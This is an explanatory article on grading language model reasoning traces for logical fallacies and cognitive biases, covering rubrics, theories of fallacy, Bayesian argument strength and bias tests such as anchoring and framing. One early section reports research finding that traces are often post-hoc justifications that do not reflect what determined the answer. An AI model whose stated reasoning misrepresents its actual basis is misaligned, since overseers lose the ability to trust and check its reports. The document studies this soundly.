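# Detecting cognitive biases and logical fallacies in language model reasoning

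## What is being graded, and who grades it?

A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on all the text before it. Developers have trained many current models to write out some working before they answer a hard question. Evaluators read that working for logical fallacies and cognitive biases. Logical fallacies are arguments whose premises support the conclusion less well than they appear to. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from a stated standard of judgement, such as the standard that irrelevant details should not affect an answer. Researchers turn the findings into scores and use them to compare models. The same model can do well in one evaluation and badly in another, partly because the graders read different texts or followed different rules about what to count.

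### The trace and the answer

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides model reasoning into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives. The reasoning trace is the text in which the model works towards its answer, and the answer is what it commits to, such as a number, a choice or a recommendation. Evaluators often split the trace into steps before grading it, commonly one per sentence. How they split it can affect the grade, because a model that puts three inferences into one long sentence has fewer steps that can be marked wrong.

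In many recent models, the trace sits in a separate thinking section, followed by a polished response that often contains tidier reasoning of its own. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes thinking sections in which the model tries a wrong assumption, notices the inconsistency and goes back, followed by responses that present a single smooth line of argument. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that steps that evaluate something made up 18.8% of the thinking sections and 5.4% of the responses. Someone who grades only the response will miss many of the moments when the model considered a bad idea and dropped it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested models that reason about images and found cases where the model settled on one answer in the thinking section, then started the task again in the response and gave a different one.

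A justification written after the answer is a different document from a reasoning trace written before it. If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model defends what it has already written. But a trace that comes before the answer may also be a defence, so the order of the text does not show which kind a grader is reading. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens (word fragments) on average. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the coming answer could be read from a model's internal activity before the trace began, and that altering this activity could change the answer. A stable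 answer does not prove that the remaining text had no effect, because checking a right answer also leaves it unchanged. Still, some of what looks like working is probably defence. A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, which is a separate question from whether its argument is good.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the name "reasoning trace". They argue that it can lead readers to see human-like steps in what are only intermediate tokens, and that this results in questionable research. The name is still in use, and a grader can judge an argument on its merits without taking a view on what produced it.

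What evaluators can read also depends on who sells the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, current in November 2026, says that the text in a Claude model's thinking section is always a summary written by a different model. The newest Claude models return an empty section unless the developer asks for the summary, and several of them may refuse a request to put their internal reasoning into the response instead. OpenAI also hides the raw text and provides a summary on request, according to its *Reasoning models* page, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's raw thoughts. Evaluators can read the raw text from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host its open models should pass that text on.

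A grader who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning may find a fallacy that the summariser introduced, or miss one that the summary left out. The studies that analyse traces step by step mostly use open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, so their findings may not apply to a hosted model whose raw trace customers cannot read.

### Graders and rubrics

A grader is the person or program that assigns a label or score. Human raters read traces and label them. An LLM judge is a language model that receives a trace and instructions and returns a label or score. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score new text. The most common kind in this field is the process reward model, which gives each step a numerical score. A formal checker is an ordinary program that tests a trace against fixed rules, and it works only on problems that can be written in a form a program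 can check.

Human raters and LLM judges normally work from a rubric, the written criteria, scale and decision rules that a grader applies. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides one for traces on questions that invite social stereotypes. It has six yes-or-no labels, each with a description and a sample passage. The overthinking label, for example, covers any trace that returns to the same answer options more than three times. Without that rule, each rater would have to decide how much doubt is too much. Two raters labelled 100 traces with the rubric. The team then checked an LLM judge against the raters' labels, used it to annotate about 250,000 more traces, and compared the results with other automated methods, including a small trained model that scores the fairness of each step. In most projects that grade at scale, people likewise set the standard on a small sample,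 and a machine applies something close to it to the rest.

### One estimate, three questions

Suppose a model must estimate how long a software project will take. The prompt describes the work, mentions that the firm's last two projects finished late and that the client is impatient, and adds that a colleague who has not seen the plans guessed 12 weeks. The model writes:

> I'll start from 12 weeks. The last two projects were late, so this firm's projects are always late, and the estimate should go up. The client is impatient, so the client will cancel if this drags on. No, that doesn't follow, because impatient clients often wait. I'll leave it out. My answer is 13 weeks.

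The step from two late projects to "always late" is a hasty generalisation, a conclusion about a whole class from too few cases. A grader needs only the prompt and the trace to find it, but the verdict depends on the rubric. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, the step is grounded, because the prompt mentions two late projects, but its validity is in doubt. They found two definitions of validity in use. The step fails the stricter one, which requires earlier steps to entail it, but passes the looser one, which requires only that it not contradict what came before. A charitable rater might also read "always" as "often" and accept the step.

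This trace alone can't settle the separate question of whether the colleague's guess moved the answer. People and language models tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one, which psychologists call anchoring. The trace looks like anchoring because it starts at 12 and ends at 13, but the model might have answered 13 without the guess. Finding out requires a paired-prompt test, which gives the model two versions of the question that differ only in a feature that should not matter. If the model answers 20 weeks without the guess and 27 when the colleague says 30, the guess is changing the answer. If it answers 13 every time, the guess had no effect, even if the trace mentions it prominently.

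Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested for anchoring by putting a sentence about a slot machine that included a number before each of 100 factual questions. They compared each prompt with a control that replaced the number with a string of Xs. In all four models tested, low numbers lowered the estimates and high numbers raised them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also identifies anchoring from the gap between estimates made with and without an anchoring number.

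The same limit applies to people. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, asked some developers whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. All then estimated their actual rate. Among those who had attended no workshop on bias, the median estimate was 10 lines an hour for developers asked about 1 line and 100 for those asked about 200. No single developer's estimate shows the bias, since someone who reports 100 lines an hour may be telling the truth. Asking people whether they were influenced does not help much either. In earlier work that the paper cites, professionals who had been strongly swayed by a customer's expectation denied it or admitted to only a slight effect.

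They also point out that a number from a competent project leader is useful evidence, and that moving towards it may improve an estimate. This is why the invented colleague has not seen the plans. If the colleague had run three similar projects, starting from 12 weeks would be sensible, and a grader who marked it as anchoring would be wrong.

The inference from the client's impatience to cancellation is a bad one, but the model recognized this and rejected it, so it is unclear whether a grader should count it. The choice greatly affects scores because long traces contain many abandoned steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps in a trace feed into which others. In the reasoning models it covers, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% carried through to a wrong one. Counting every bad step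 would therefore produce very different scores from counting only the steps that support the answer. These figures come from mathematics and science problems, with an LLM judge deciding which steps were wrong, so the proportions for everyday judgement could be quite different. Some unused steps were also never rejected, only left unresolved.

One reason not to count rejected steps is that a model that tests its ideas will write down more bad ones, so counting them penalises checking. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that errors under a deliberately false assumption, as in a proof by contradiction, should be treated differently from ordinary errors. But an evaluator may want to know that a line of thought came up, particularly an ugly one. The rubric in *BiasTrace* leans towards counting rejected steps. It marks whether a behaviour is present in the trace, and its example of an unsupported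 assumption about a social group is a tentative thought that begins with "So maybe". Either policy is defensible, but readers need to know which one the graders followed to interpret a score. Where a provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, the issue may never come up, because the summary can omit rejected steps.

### Why grade the text at all?

Checking answers takes less work than reading traces and leaves less room for dispute, but a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a setting where a formal checker could do the grading. They trained small models on artificial school arithmetic problems whose generator records every quantity and what it depends on. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace.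 More than half of those traces had no mistake in form or arithmetic but used a quantity that the problem did not call for. Such an error can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a step that adds the wrong one still reaches the right total.

The same team trained other models on traces from unrelated problems, and those models still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly without producing a single valid trace. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and an invalid trace does not rule out useful computation inside the model. But the pattern also appears on harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions. Ramineni and colleagues raise the practical worry that a model that gives a good answer with a bad argument may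 get the answer wrong when the situation changes.

Many questions also have no answer key. Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, noted that the correct decision in a software dilemma is often hard to establish. They avoided part of the problem by using paired prompts and counting how often a model's decision flipped when only the wording changed, regardless of which decision was right. They used a formal checker to confirm that both wordings called for the same decision. A flip shows that the wording mattered, but someone still has to read the model's argument to judge whether it is sound.

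The project estimate, for example, cannot be checked against a known answer, because the work has not begun. The firm will eventually learn how long the job took, but one finish date cannot show whether the estimate was sound or lucky. Even if the project does take 13 weeks, two late projects will still be weak evidence for the claim "always late".

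## What counts as a logical fallacy in a model's reasoning?

Marking "always late" as a fallacy depends on an account of what a fallacy is, and philosophers have several. They usually start with a definition that Charles Hamblin reported in his 1970 book *Fallacies*, that a fallacious argument is one that "seems to be valid but is not so". An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Hamblin wrote that nearly everyone since Aristotle had taught this definition of a fallacy, and he thought textbooks covered the subject badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* notes that the definition was less widely accepted than he suggested, and divides it into three conditions: a fallacy is an argument, it is invalid, and it appears to be valid. Philosophers have challenged all three, and each causes problems when applied to a reasoning trace.

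### Hamblin's three conditions

Much of a trace consists of restating the question, planning, arithmetic and remarks that something looks odd, rather than argument. Only text that offers one claim as a reason for another can be a fallacy in Hamblin's sense, and it can be hard to tell which text does this. Govier, in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, discusses a billboard that read "Jesus Christ died for our sins. Trust him." A reader can take the first sentence as a reason for the second, perhaps as an appeal to pity, or take the two as separate statements. Govier thinks some cases like this have no right answer. A trace that reads "The client is impatient. The estimate should go up" is ambiguous in the same way. Some traditional fallacies are not arguments on any reading, such as the loaded question "When did the firm stop missing its deadlines?", which presupposes that the firm used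 to miss them.

Under the appearance condition, a fallacy must seem valid to someone, so the same step is a fallacy for a reader who falls for it and a mere mistake for one who doesn't. Several theorists dropped the condition for that reason. The logician Ralph Johnson proposed replacing it with frequency, so that a fallacy is a type of mistake common enough to be worth learning about. Without some such condition, every error would count as a fallacy, even a model writing 7 × 8 = 54, which few people would class with circular reasoning. A rubric that keeps the appearance condition therefore requires raters to judge both whether the step is bad and whether it would fool a reasonable reader.

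Validity is the weakest of the three. It fails to rule out some bad arguments. If the only way to know that every member of a committee went to Eton is to check each member, then "Every member went to Eton, and Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque went to Eton" is valid but useless. It begs the question, since nobody could know the first premise without already knowing the conclusion. Validity also rules out many good forecasts, diagnoses and conclusions from experiments, because they go beyond what their premises guarantee.

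*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai et al., 2023), a set of texts for testing how well people and models identify fallacies, defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition includes every reasonable weather forecast, because the evidence for a forecast does not entail it. It also excludes circular arguments ("C because C"), whose premises do entail their conclusions, even though MAFALDA lists circular reasoning as a fallacy. In practice, annotators rely on the descriptions of the individual fallacies, which are less strict.

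Johnson and Anthony Blair suggested a better way to judge everyday arguments, by checking whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. By that standard, the two late projects are relevant to the claim that the firm is always late but far from sufficient to establish it. A grader who can only mark arguments "valid" or "invalid" can't record that difference.

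### Affirming the consequent

Logicians divide fallacies into formal ones, whose fault lies in the pattern of the argument, and informal ones, whose fault depends on what the words mean and what else is true. The standard example of a formal fallacy is affirming the consequent, which means concluding that P is true from the premises "if P then Q" and "Q is true".

Paglieri (2016), in *Don’t worry, be gappy!*, illustrates affirming the consequent with the conditional "If a bird is a flamingo, then it is pink." Someone who accepts this can conclude that a flamingo is pink and that a bird that is not pink is not a flamingo. But they cannot conclude that a pink bird is a flamingo. A roseate spoonbill is also pink, so it makes both premises true and the conclusion false. One such counterexample is enough to show that the pattern is invalid.

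That still doesn't show that everyone who reasons this way is making a mistake. Paglieri compares two arguments with the same pattern. One is hopeless: chimpanzees are primates, King Kong is a primate, so King Kong is a chimpanzee. In the other, someone who gets a fever whenever they have the flu wakes up with a fever and concludes that they have the flu. This is a reasonable first guess if other causes of fever are unlikely.

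Models produce arguments of this kind when they look for the cause of something. Suppose a model is investigating a fault on a shopping site and writes: "If the cache is stale, the page will show the old price. The page shows the old price. So the cache is stale." (A cache is a stored copy that saves the site from fetching the data again.) This affirms the consequent if it is meant as a proof, but it may be a good inference to the best explanation, depending on what else could have left the old price on the page. If staff often forget to update the price list, the argument is poor. Govier describes a speaker who predicts an autumn election from a spring of government propaganda, and points out that the speaker's opening words, "I think", favour reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation.

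The philosopher Gerald Massey argued that even formal fallacies are hard to prove, because valid arguments can fit invalid patterns too. Govier gives an example: the table is brown, nothing brown is green, so the table is not green. This argument is plainly valid, but someone could write it as "A, B, therefore not C", which is an invalid pattern. Govier replies to Massey that people can usually understand an argument well enough to choose a paraphrase that keeps what matters. The verdict therefore depends on a judgement about what the arguer meant, made before any formal test begins. A formal checker that works on a translated trace depends on the translation in the same way. If the translation loses a premise the argument needs, the checker will reject a good argument.

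### Schemes, rules and probabilities

Informal fallacies have no such pattern to test. Irving Copi's 1961 textbook *Introduction to Logic* explained eighteen, including attacks on the arguer (ad hominem), appeals to authority, equivocation (a word that changes its meaning partway through) and the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Most resemble legitimate arguments. For example, it is fair to question a witness's credibility in court because the witness is the defendant's friend. Since the 1970s, theorists have tried to explain how to tell the legitimate arguments from the fallacies, and three of their answers are useful for grading.

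Douglas Walton started from common patterns of argument, which he called schemes. In the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is accepted because an expert in the subject asserts it on the basis of that expertise. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which here are whether the person is really an expert in the subject and whether they made the claim in a professional capacity. If both answers are yes, there is a presumption in favour of the conclusion, which later information can overturn. If either answer is unclear, the argument is weak, and if either is no, the presumption is lost. For Walton, a bad argument is a fallacy only if it also appears correct and seriously obstructs the purpose of the conversation.

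Critical questions convert easily into a rubric, but answering them may require facts that are in neither the prompt nor the trace. They also don't cover every fallacy. Tindale uses critical questions in *An Introduction to the Study of Fallaciousness*, but points out that the straw man, which misrepresents a position in order to refute it, has no legitimate version that the questions could help identify.

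In their theory of pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst set out ten rules for two parties who want to resolve a disagreement reasonably, and they count every violation as a fallacy. Threatening an opponent breaks the rule against preventing the other side from speaking. Refusing to defend a claim when challenged breaks another, so evading the burden of proof is a fallacy even though it involves no bad inference. Under this definition, a fallacy doesn't have to meet any of Hamblin's three conditions. Paglieri reports an objection from the logician John Woods, who asked which rule a hasty generalisation is supposed to break.

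A trace usually has only one party, so rules about letting the other side speak mostly don't apply. The theory fits the finished response better, because the response is addressed to a user who may disagree. Some rules still apply to traces, though. If a model writes down an objection to its own view and then refutes a weakened version of it, a grader can call that a straw man even without a second speaker.

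In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) treat the strength of an argument as a matter of probability. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. An argument is strong when the evidence would be much more likely if the conclusion were true than if it were false. This explains why "God exists, because God exists" is a bad argument even though it is valid, because it doesn't change anyone's confidence that God exists. Their account also explains why arguments of the same type vary in strength. They compare the warning that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use with the warning that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, the first would be a much stronger reason against legalisation, because people mind heroin use more.

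### "No test found harm, so it is safe"

The argument from ignorance shows best what the Bayesian account adds. Suppose a model is assessing a food additive and writes, "No test found harm, so it is safe." Hahn and Oaksford work through the same kind of argument for a drug. The probability that the additive is safe, given a negative test, is

P(safe | negative) = P(negative | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(negative | safe) × P(safe) + P(negative | harmful) × P(harmful)]

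Suppose P(safe) and P(harmful) are both 0.5, and a test gives a false alarm on 10% of safe additives, so a safe additive tests negative 90% of the time. If the test catches 90% of harmful additives, it misses 10%. The probability that an additive is safe after one negative result is then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. If the test catches only 20%, it misses 80%, and the probability is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. One negative result is therefore good evidence of safety with the first test, but barely better than no test with the second.

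A grader who labels by form can't tell these cases apart, because both traces contain the same sentence and both conclude that something is so because nobody has found otherwise. The grader will flag both if the rubric defines an argument from ignorance that way, and pass both if it exempts conclusions from safety tests. Whether the reasoning is fallacious depends on whether the test would probably have found the harm, which the grader can't learn from the sentence alone.

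Starting beliefs matter too:

| Probability of safety before the test | After a negative from the test that catches 90% | After a negative from the test that catches 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, the additive looks very safe after the weak test, but almost all of that confidence was there before the test. Hahn and Oaksford separate how convinced people end up from how much the argument changed their belief. This matters for grading because a grader who already believes the conclusion may pass a step that adds no support for it. The change can be measured without agreeing on the prior odds of safety, since a negative result multiplies those odds by 9 in the strong test and by 1.125 in the weak one, whatever they were. It would take 19 independent negative results from the weak test to match one from the strong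 test.

Walton and others object that nobody has these numbers. Hahn and Oaksford reply that rough values are enough if one checks whether the verdict depends on them. Here the verdict mostly doesn't depend on the exact values. A test that catches 85% of harms gives 0.86 and one that catches 95% gives 0.95, so a grader needs only a fair idea of how good the test is. Sometimes the grader lacks even that, and should then conclude that the trace doesn't give enough information to tell.

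People seem to make such distinctions without doing the arithmetic. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, ran experiments on how people judge arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. In the experiment on arguments from ignorance, as Paglieri describes it, participants read short dialogues about a drug's side effects and judged how far a listener would accept the argument. The dialogues varied in what the listener already believed, whether the evidence came from one experiment or fifty, and whether those experiments had found side effects. All three affected the judgements, in close agreement with the Bayesian predictions.

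### The case against fallacies

If good and bad arguments share the same patterns, fallacies may not be a distinct kind of error. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue this in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* with a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. Post hoc reasoning, for example, infers that one event caused another because it came first. Under a strict definition, the arguer treats the order of events as proof, which is clearly a mistake but one that hardly anyone makes. Under a looser definition, the arguer thinks the order makes a cause plausible, which people do constantly and often rightly. Only background knowledge separates the good inferences from the bad ones. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom has good reason to suspect the mushroom, but someone whose cold clears up three days after taking a homeopathic pill has very little reason to credit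 the pill, because colds clear up anyway and no known mechanism connects the two.

Boudry returned to the argument in 2026 in *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion. He added that clear fallacies are hard to find in real life, so students whose professor sends them out to collect some end up lowering their standards for what counts as one. This should worry anyone who designs a rubric, because an LLM judge told to list the fallacies in a trace has much the same assignment.

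Govier replies to earlier sceptics that some real texts cannot be read charitably. She quotes a chain letter that promises luck to people who copy it and misfortune to people who don't. In the letter, one man forgot it and lost his job, then sent his copies and found a better one, while a woman who did not believe in it died nine days later. These stories are the letter's only evidence, and its whole purpose is to make readers think that the copying caused the luck. Reading it as anything but post hoc reasoning would mean ignoring that purpose. A different reply, published on the sceptics' site The NESS (2017), is that the fork exists but does not make fallacies useless in practical critical thinking.

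The sceptics seem right about labels, but their argument doesn't show that the errors are absent. The fork is a strong argument against grading by pattern, yet "always late" is a bad inference whether or not hasty generalisation is a legitimate category. Their claim that blatant fallacies are rare is about people, and models may differ. *Follow My Lead* (2025), which tries to improve how models classify fallacies, states that models frequently produce them in their own reasoning. Any count behind such a statement will depend on which side of the fork its definition of a fallacy falls on.

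### Reading a trace

Most arguments leave something out. "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal" omits the premise that all men are mortal, and people accept the argument anyway. David Godden and Frank Zenker argued that affirming the consequent is different because its missing premise, that other explanations are unlikely, is what is in dispute and should be stated. Paglieri replied that the Socrates argument depends just as much on its missing premise, and that omitting a premise is a fault only if the premise is unclear or controversial.

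This rule is workable for traces, but a grader can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", and a grader who always did so would never find a fallacy. Govier recommends interpreting arguments with moderate charity, staying close to the text and its context. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The train leaves at nine, so we should set off by eight." Leaving out the travel time is harmless if the station is 50 minutes away according to the prompt. If it is only five minutes away, the model has probably misread the distance, and the fault is a false premise, which many rubrics score separately from a bad inference.

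Appeals to authority need the same care. Models often rely on sources, as people do for most of what they know about medicine or history. Helwe and colleagues describe the fallacy as reliance on an authority whose expertise is missing or questionable, and they exempt scientific consensus. But their accompanying template, roughly "E, seen as an authority on the matter, claims P, therefore P", also fits sound appeals. A grader using only the template would mark down a trace that takes a function's default setting from the software's official manual, even though that reasoning is sound unless there is reason to think the manual is out of date.

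The more firmly a model states a conclusion, the more support the conclusion needs. "The cache is probably stale, so I'll check that first" needs much less evidence than "The cache is stale," and a grader who ignores the "probably" will find a fallacy that isn't there. A grader can also make the opposite mistake and let the hedge excuse everything after it. If the model never checks the cache but tells the user in its final answer that the cache is the cause, the answer claims more than the trace supports. In that case, the grader should compare the evidence with the final wording.

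The hardest distinction is between a step that a model relies on and one that it only entertains. A model relies on a step if a later step or the answer uses it as a reason, and only entertains it if nothing later in the trace does. One way to check is to cross the step out and see whether the written argument for the answer changes. In the software estimate, crossing out the client's supposed cancellation changes nothing, because the model had already dropped it. Crossing out "always late" removes the stated reason for going above 12 weeks, so the estimate relies on that step.

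The check is whether the written argument relies on a step, even if the answer would hold without it. A model that gives two independent reasons for an answer relies on both, though the answer may hold with either one removed. A model can also explicitly reject a step and still rely on it later. For example, it can write "that doesn't follow" and, ten sentences later, add a week "in case the client cancels", which uses the rejected step again. The check can't show what actually produced the answer, which is a question of faithfulness.

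Researchers disagree about how to treat reasoning steps that lead nowhere. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) concerns models that generate a standard kind of software design diagram. It cites earlier work that found speculative branching, self-contradiction and repeated reversals of decisions in DeepSeek-R1's traces, and it likens these to failures in its own classification of reasoning quality. Constant reversals may well be a defect for someone who wants a clean design, but they are not fallacies, because changing one's mind is not an argument. Two contradictory ideas are a logical problem only if the model goes on to rely on both.

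### Different lists, different labels

Graders who agree on all of this may still use different lists of fallacies. Helwe and colleagues count 13 fallacies in Aristotle's list and more than 300 in the longest modern one. Datasets for testing software mostly use 5 to 18 types, and sometimes have none in common. MAFALDA merges these types into 23, leaving out categories that seemed too broad, such as the general appeal to emotion, and rhetorical devices that involve no argument, such as repetition. A longer list may only divide the same errors more finely, without being stricter, and no annotator can remember 300 definitions.

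These lists come from politics, advertising and debate, and some of their entries are unlikely to turn up in a model's working on a geometry problem. Other researchers build lists from the traces. For *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a language model went through batches of defects from three models' traces and added a category only when a defect didn't fit an existing one. Its categories for logical reasoning include confusing necessary with sufficient conditions, reversing an inequality and wrongly assuming independence. Affirming the consequent would fall under the first of these, though the list doesn't use that name. While developing the *BiasTrace* rubric, researchers also asked Claude to group similar errors into about ten broad categories. Such lists suit the material better, but they leave out any errors missed by the model that compiled them.

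Even when annotators use the same list of fallacies, two different labels can be reasonable for one passage. Helwe and colleagues give the example of someone who argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because they won the last one. One annotator may label this false causality because they think the earlier win has nothing to do with the later one. Another may accept that winning brings some advantage, but label it causal oversimplification because the argument ignores everything else. Tindale discusses a letter to a newspaper which argued that same-sex marriage would lead to legal polygamy. The argument is a slippery slope if the writer means that one change will cause the other, and a bad appeal to precedent if the writer means that the two cases are alike. Annotators may also disagree because their background knowledge differs. A warning to use disinfectant or catch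 Covid-19 may look sensible to one reader and like an appeal to fear to another who knows how the virus spreads.

MAFALDA allows for this by giving each passage a set of acceptable labels and counting any one of them as correct. The set can include "no fallacy", so that a grader isn't penalized for leaving the passage unlabeled. A passage with two separate faults appears twice, and the grader has to find both. A scheme that permits only one label per passage would score the two readers of the New Hampshire argument as disagreeing, although both saw that one past win is a poor reason to predict another.

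## What counts as a cognitive bias, and how is one shown?

A cognitive bias shows up only over many judgements, whereas a grader can find a hasty generalisation in a single trace. To find a bias, somebody must first define an unbiased judgement. The idea of cognitive bias comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in a 1974 article in *Science* that people judge uncertain things by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are usually useful but also lead to systematic errors. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

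Under that definition, the error must be systematic. If the estimates had scattered widely but in the same way in both groups, people would have been inaccurate without being biased by the wheel. Calling something an error also implies a standard, which is easy to agree on here because a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa. The two groups should have given about the same estimates, whatever the true percentage was.

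### Three standards

Some questions have a correct answer that can be computed. Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told some people that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The share of engineers in the pool is the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high with the first pool as with the second ((70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70)), however revealing the sketch is. Someone who would answer 50% with 30 engineers should therefore answer about 84% with 70. People gave nearly the same answers in both cases, an error known as base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in a language model as a systematic and reproducible departure from correct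 answers that can be computed.

Logical validity is another standard. People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine to many readers, but it has the same invalid pattern as "All flowers need water, dogs need water, so dogs are flowers." Someone who calls one valid and the other invalid is judging the arguments by their conclusions. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar content effects in language models.

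The most important standard for testing models requires only that they give the same answer to equivalent questions. *Framing (risk and attribute)*, a collection of test questions, includes one about a liquid spill on a hard drive that holds 12 GB of personal data. Option A saves 3 GB. Option B offers a 1/4 chance of saving all 12 GB and a 3/4 chance of saving nothing. The same choice can be described in terms of losses: A loses 9 GB, and B offers a 3/4 chance of losing everything and a 1/4 chance of losing nothing. Neither option is the right answer, but anyone who picks A in one wording should pick A in the other. People often switch. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known version, about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% when they were described as deaths.

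This works only if the two questions are equivalent. EBSCO's *Framing effect (psychology)* (2020) separates equivalency frames, which present logically equivalent options, from emphasis frames, which highlight different aspects of a situation. A prompt that describes a drug's benefits and one that describes its side effects supply different information, so the answers can reasonably differ. Even logically equivalent wordings can carry hints. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have pointed out that speakers tend to call a glass "half empty" when it used to be full, and a listener who infers this isn't making a mistake.

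Some researchers use "cognitive bias" more broadly. In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues include primacy and recency bias (preferences for whatever comes early or late in a prompt), as well as biases towards common tokens and majority classes. The standard is still whether a model responds differently to equivalent prompts, since reordering a list of options doesn't change what they are.

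### Sensible shortcuts and doubtful standards

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that many supposed biases are sensible heuristics, or artefacts of the standard or wording researchers chose. A simple rule can do well when information is scarce and the future is uncertain, as in most real decisions. Some errors also shrink when the question is worded differently. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy people. Most people badly overestimate the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage presented such problems as counts, many more people got the right answer. In this example, 10 out of 1,000 patients are ill and 8 of those test positive, while 95 of the 990 healthy patients also test positive, so the chance is 8 out of 103, or about 8%.

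Some researchers defend anchoring as rational, too. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues asked how people would estimate numbers if they made the best use of limited time and mental effort. Someone who starts from a number at hand and adjusts it step by step should stop when the next step would take more time and effort than the added accuracy is worth. The estimate therefore stays somewhat too close to the starting number.

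Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in 1996 that rewording reduces such errors without removing them, and that many biases, including anchoring, appear in judgements that don't involve the probability of a single event. Even if a shortcut is a good policy, it is useful to know when it gives wrong answers. A hospital that uses a model to estimate doses needs to know whether an irrelevant number in the notes changes the estimate, even if the same number would also influence people.

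The complaint about standards is harder to answer, and it applies to current tests of language models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates representativeness bias (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype) with an electrician and a therapist, one of whom wears overalls and boots and the other dress trousers and a shirt. According to the paper, picking the smartly dressed person as the therapist is biased, because either is equally likely to be the therapist. That is wrong by the computable standard. Suppose 60% of electricians and 2% of therapists wear overalls to work, and 10% of electricians and 50% of therapists wear dress clothes. The probability that the electrician wears overalls and the therapist wears dress clothes is then 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.30, and the probability of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.002, so the odds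 are 150 to 1 that the smartly dressed person is the therapist. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would favor the same pairing, so a model that answers "it could be either" is ignoring evidence.

They also discuss an answer from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that was asked which of two men was more likely to be a photographer. The model chose the one with tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, while noting that clothing has no definitive link to profession. The paper calls this irrational. But under probability theory, it is rational to favor the option that weak evidence supports while acknowledging that the evidence is weak.

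Preferences cause a similar problem. Another of the paper's examples offers a choice between a guaranteed 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the paper counts the safe choice as biased. But someone who needs 100 coins for the bus home has good reason to take them. The safe choice is an error only if the goal is the highest average payout, and that goal isn't stated in the question.

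### How a bias differs from a fallacy

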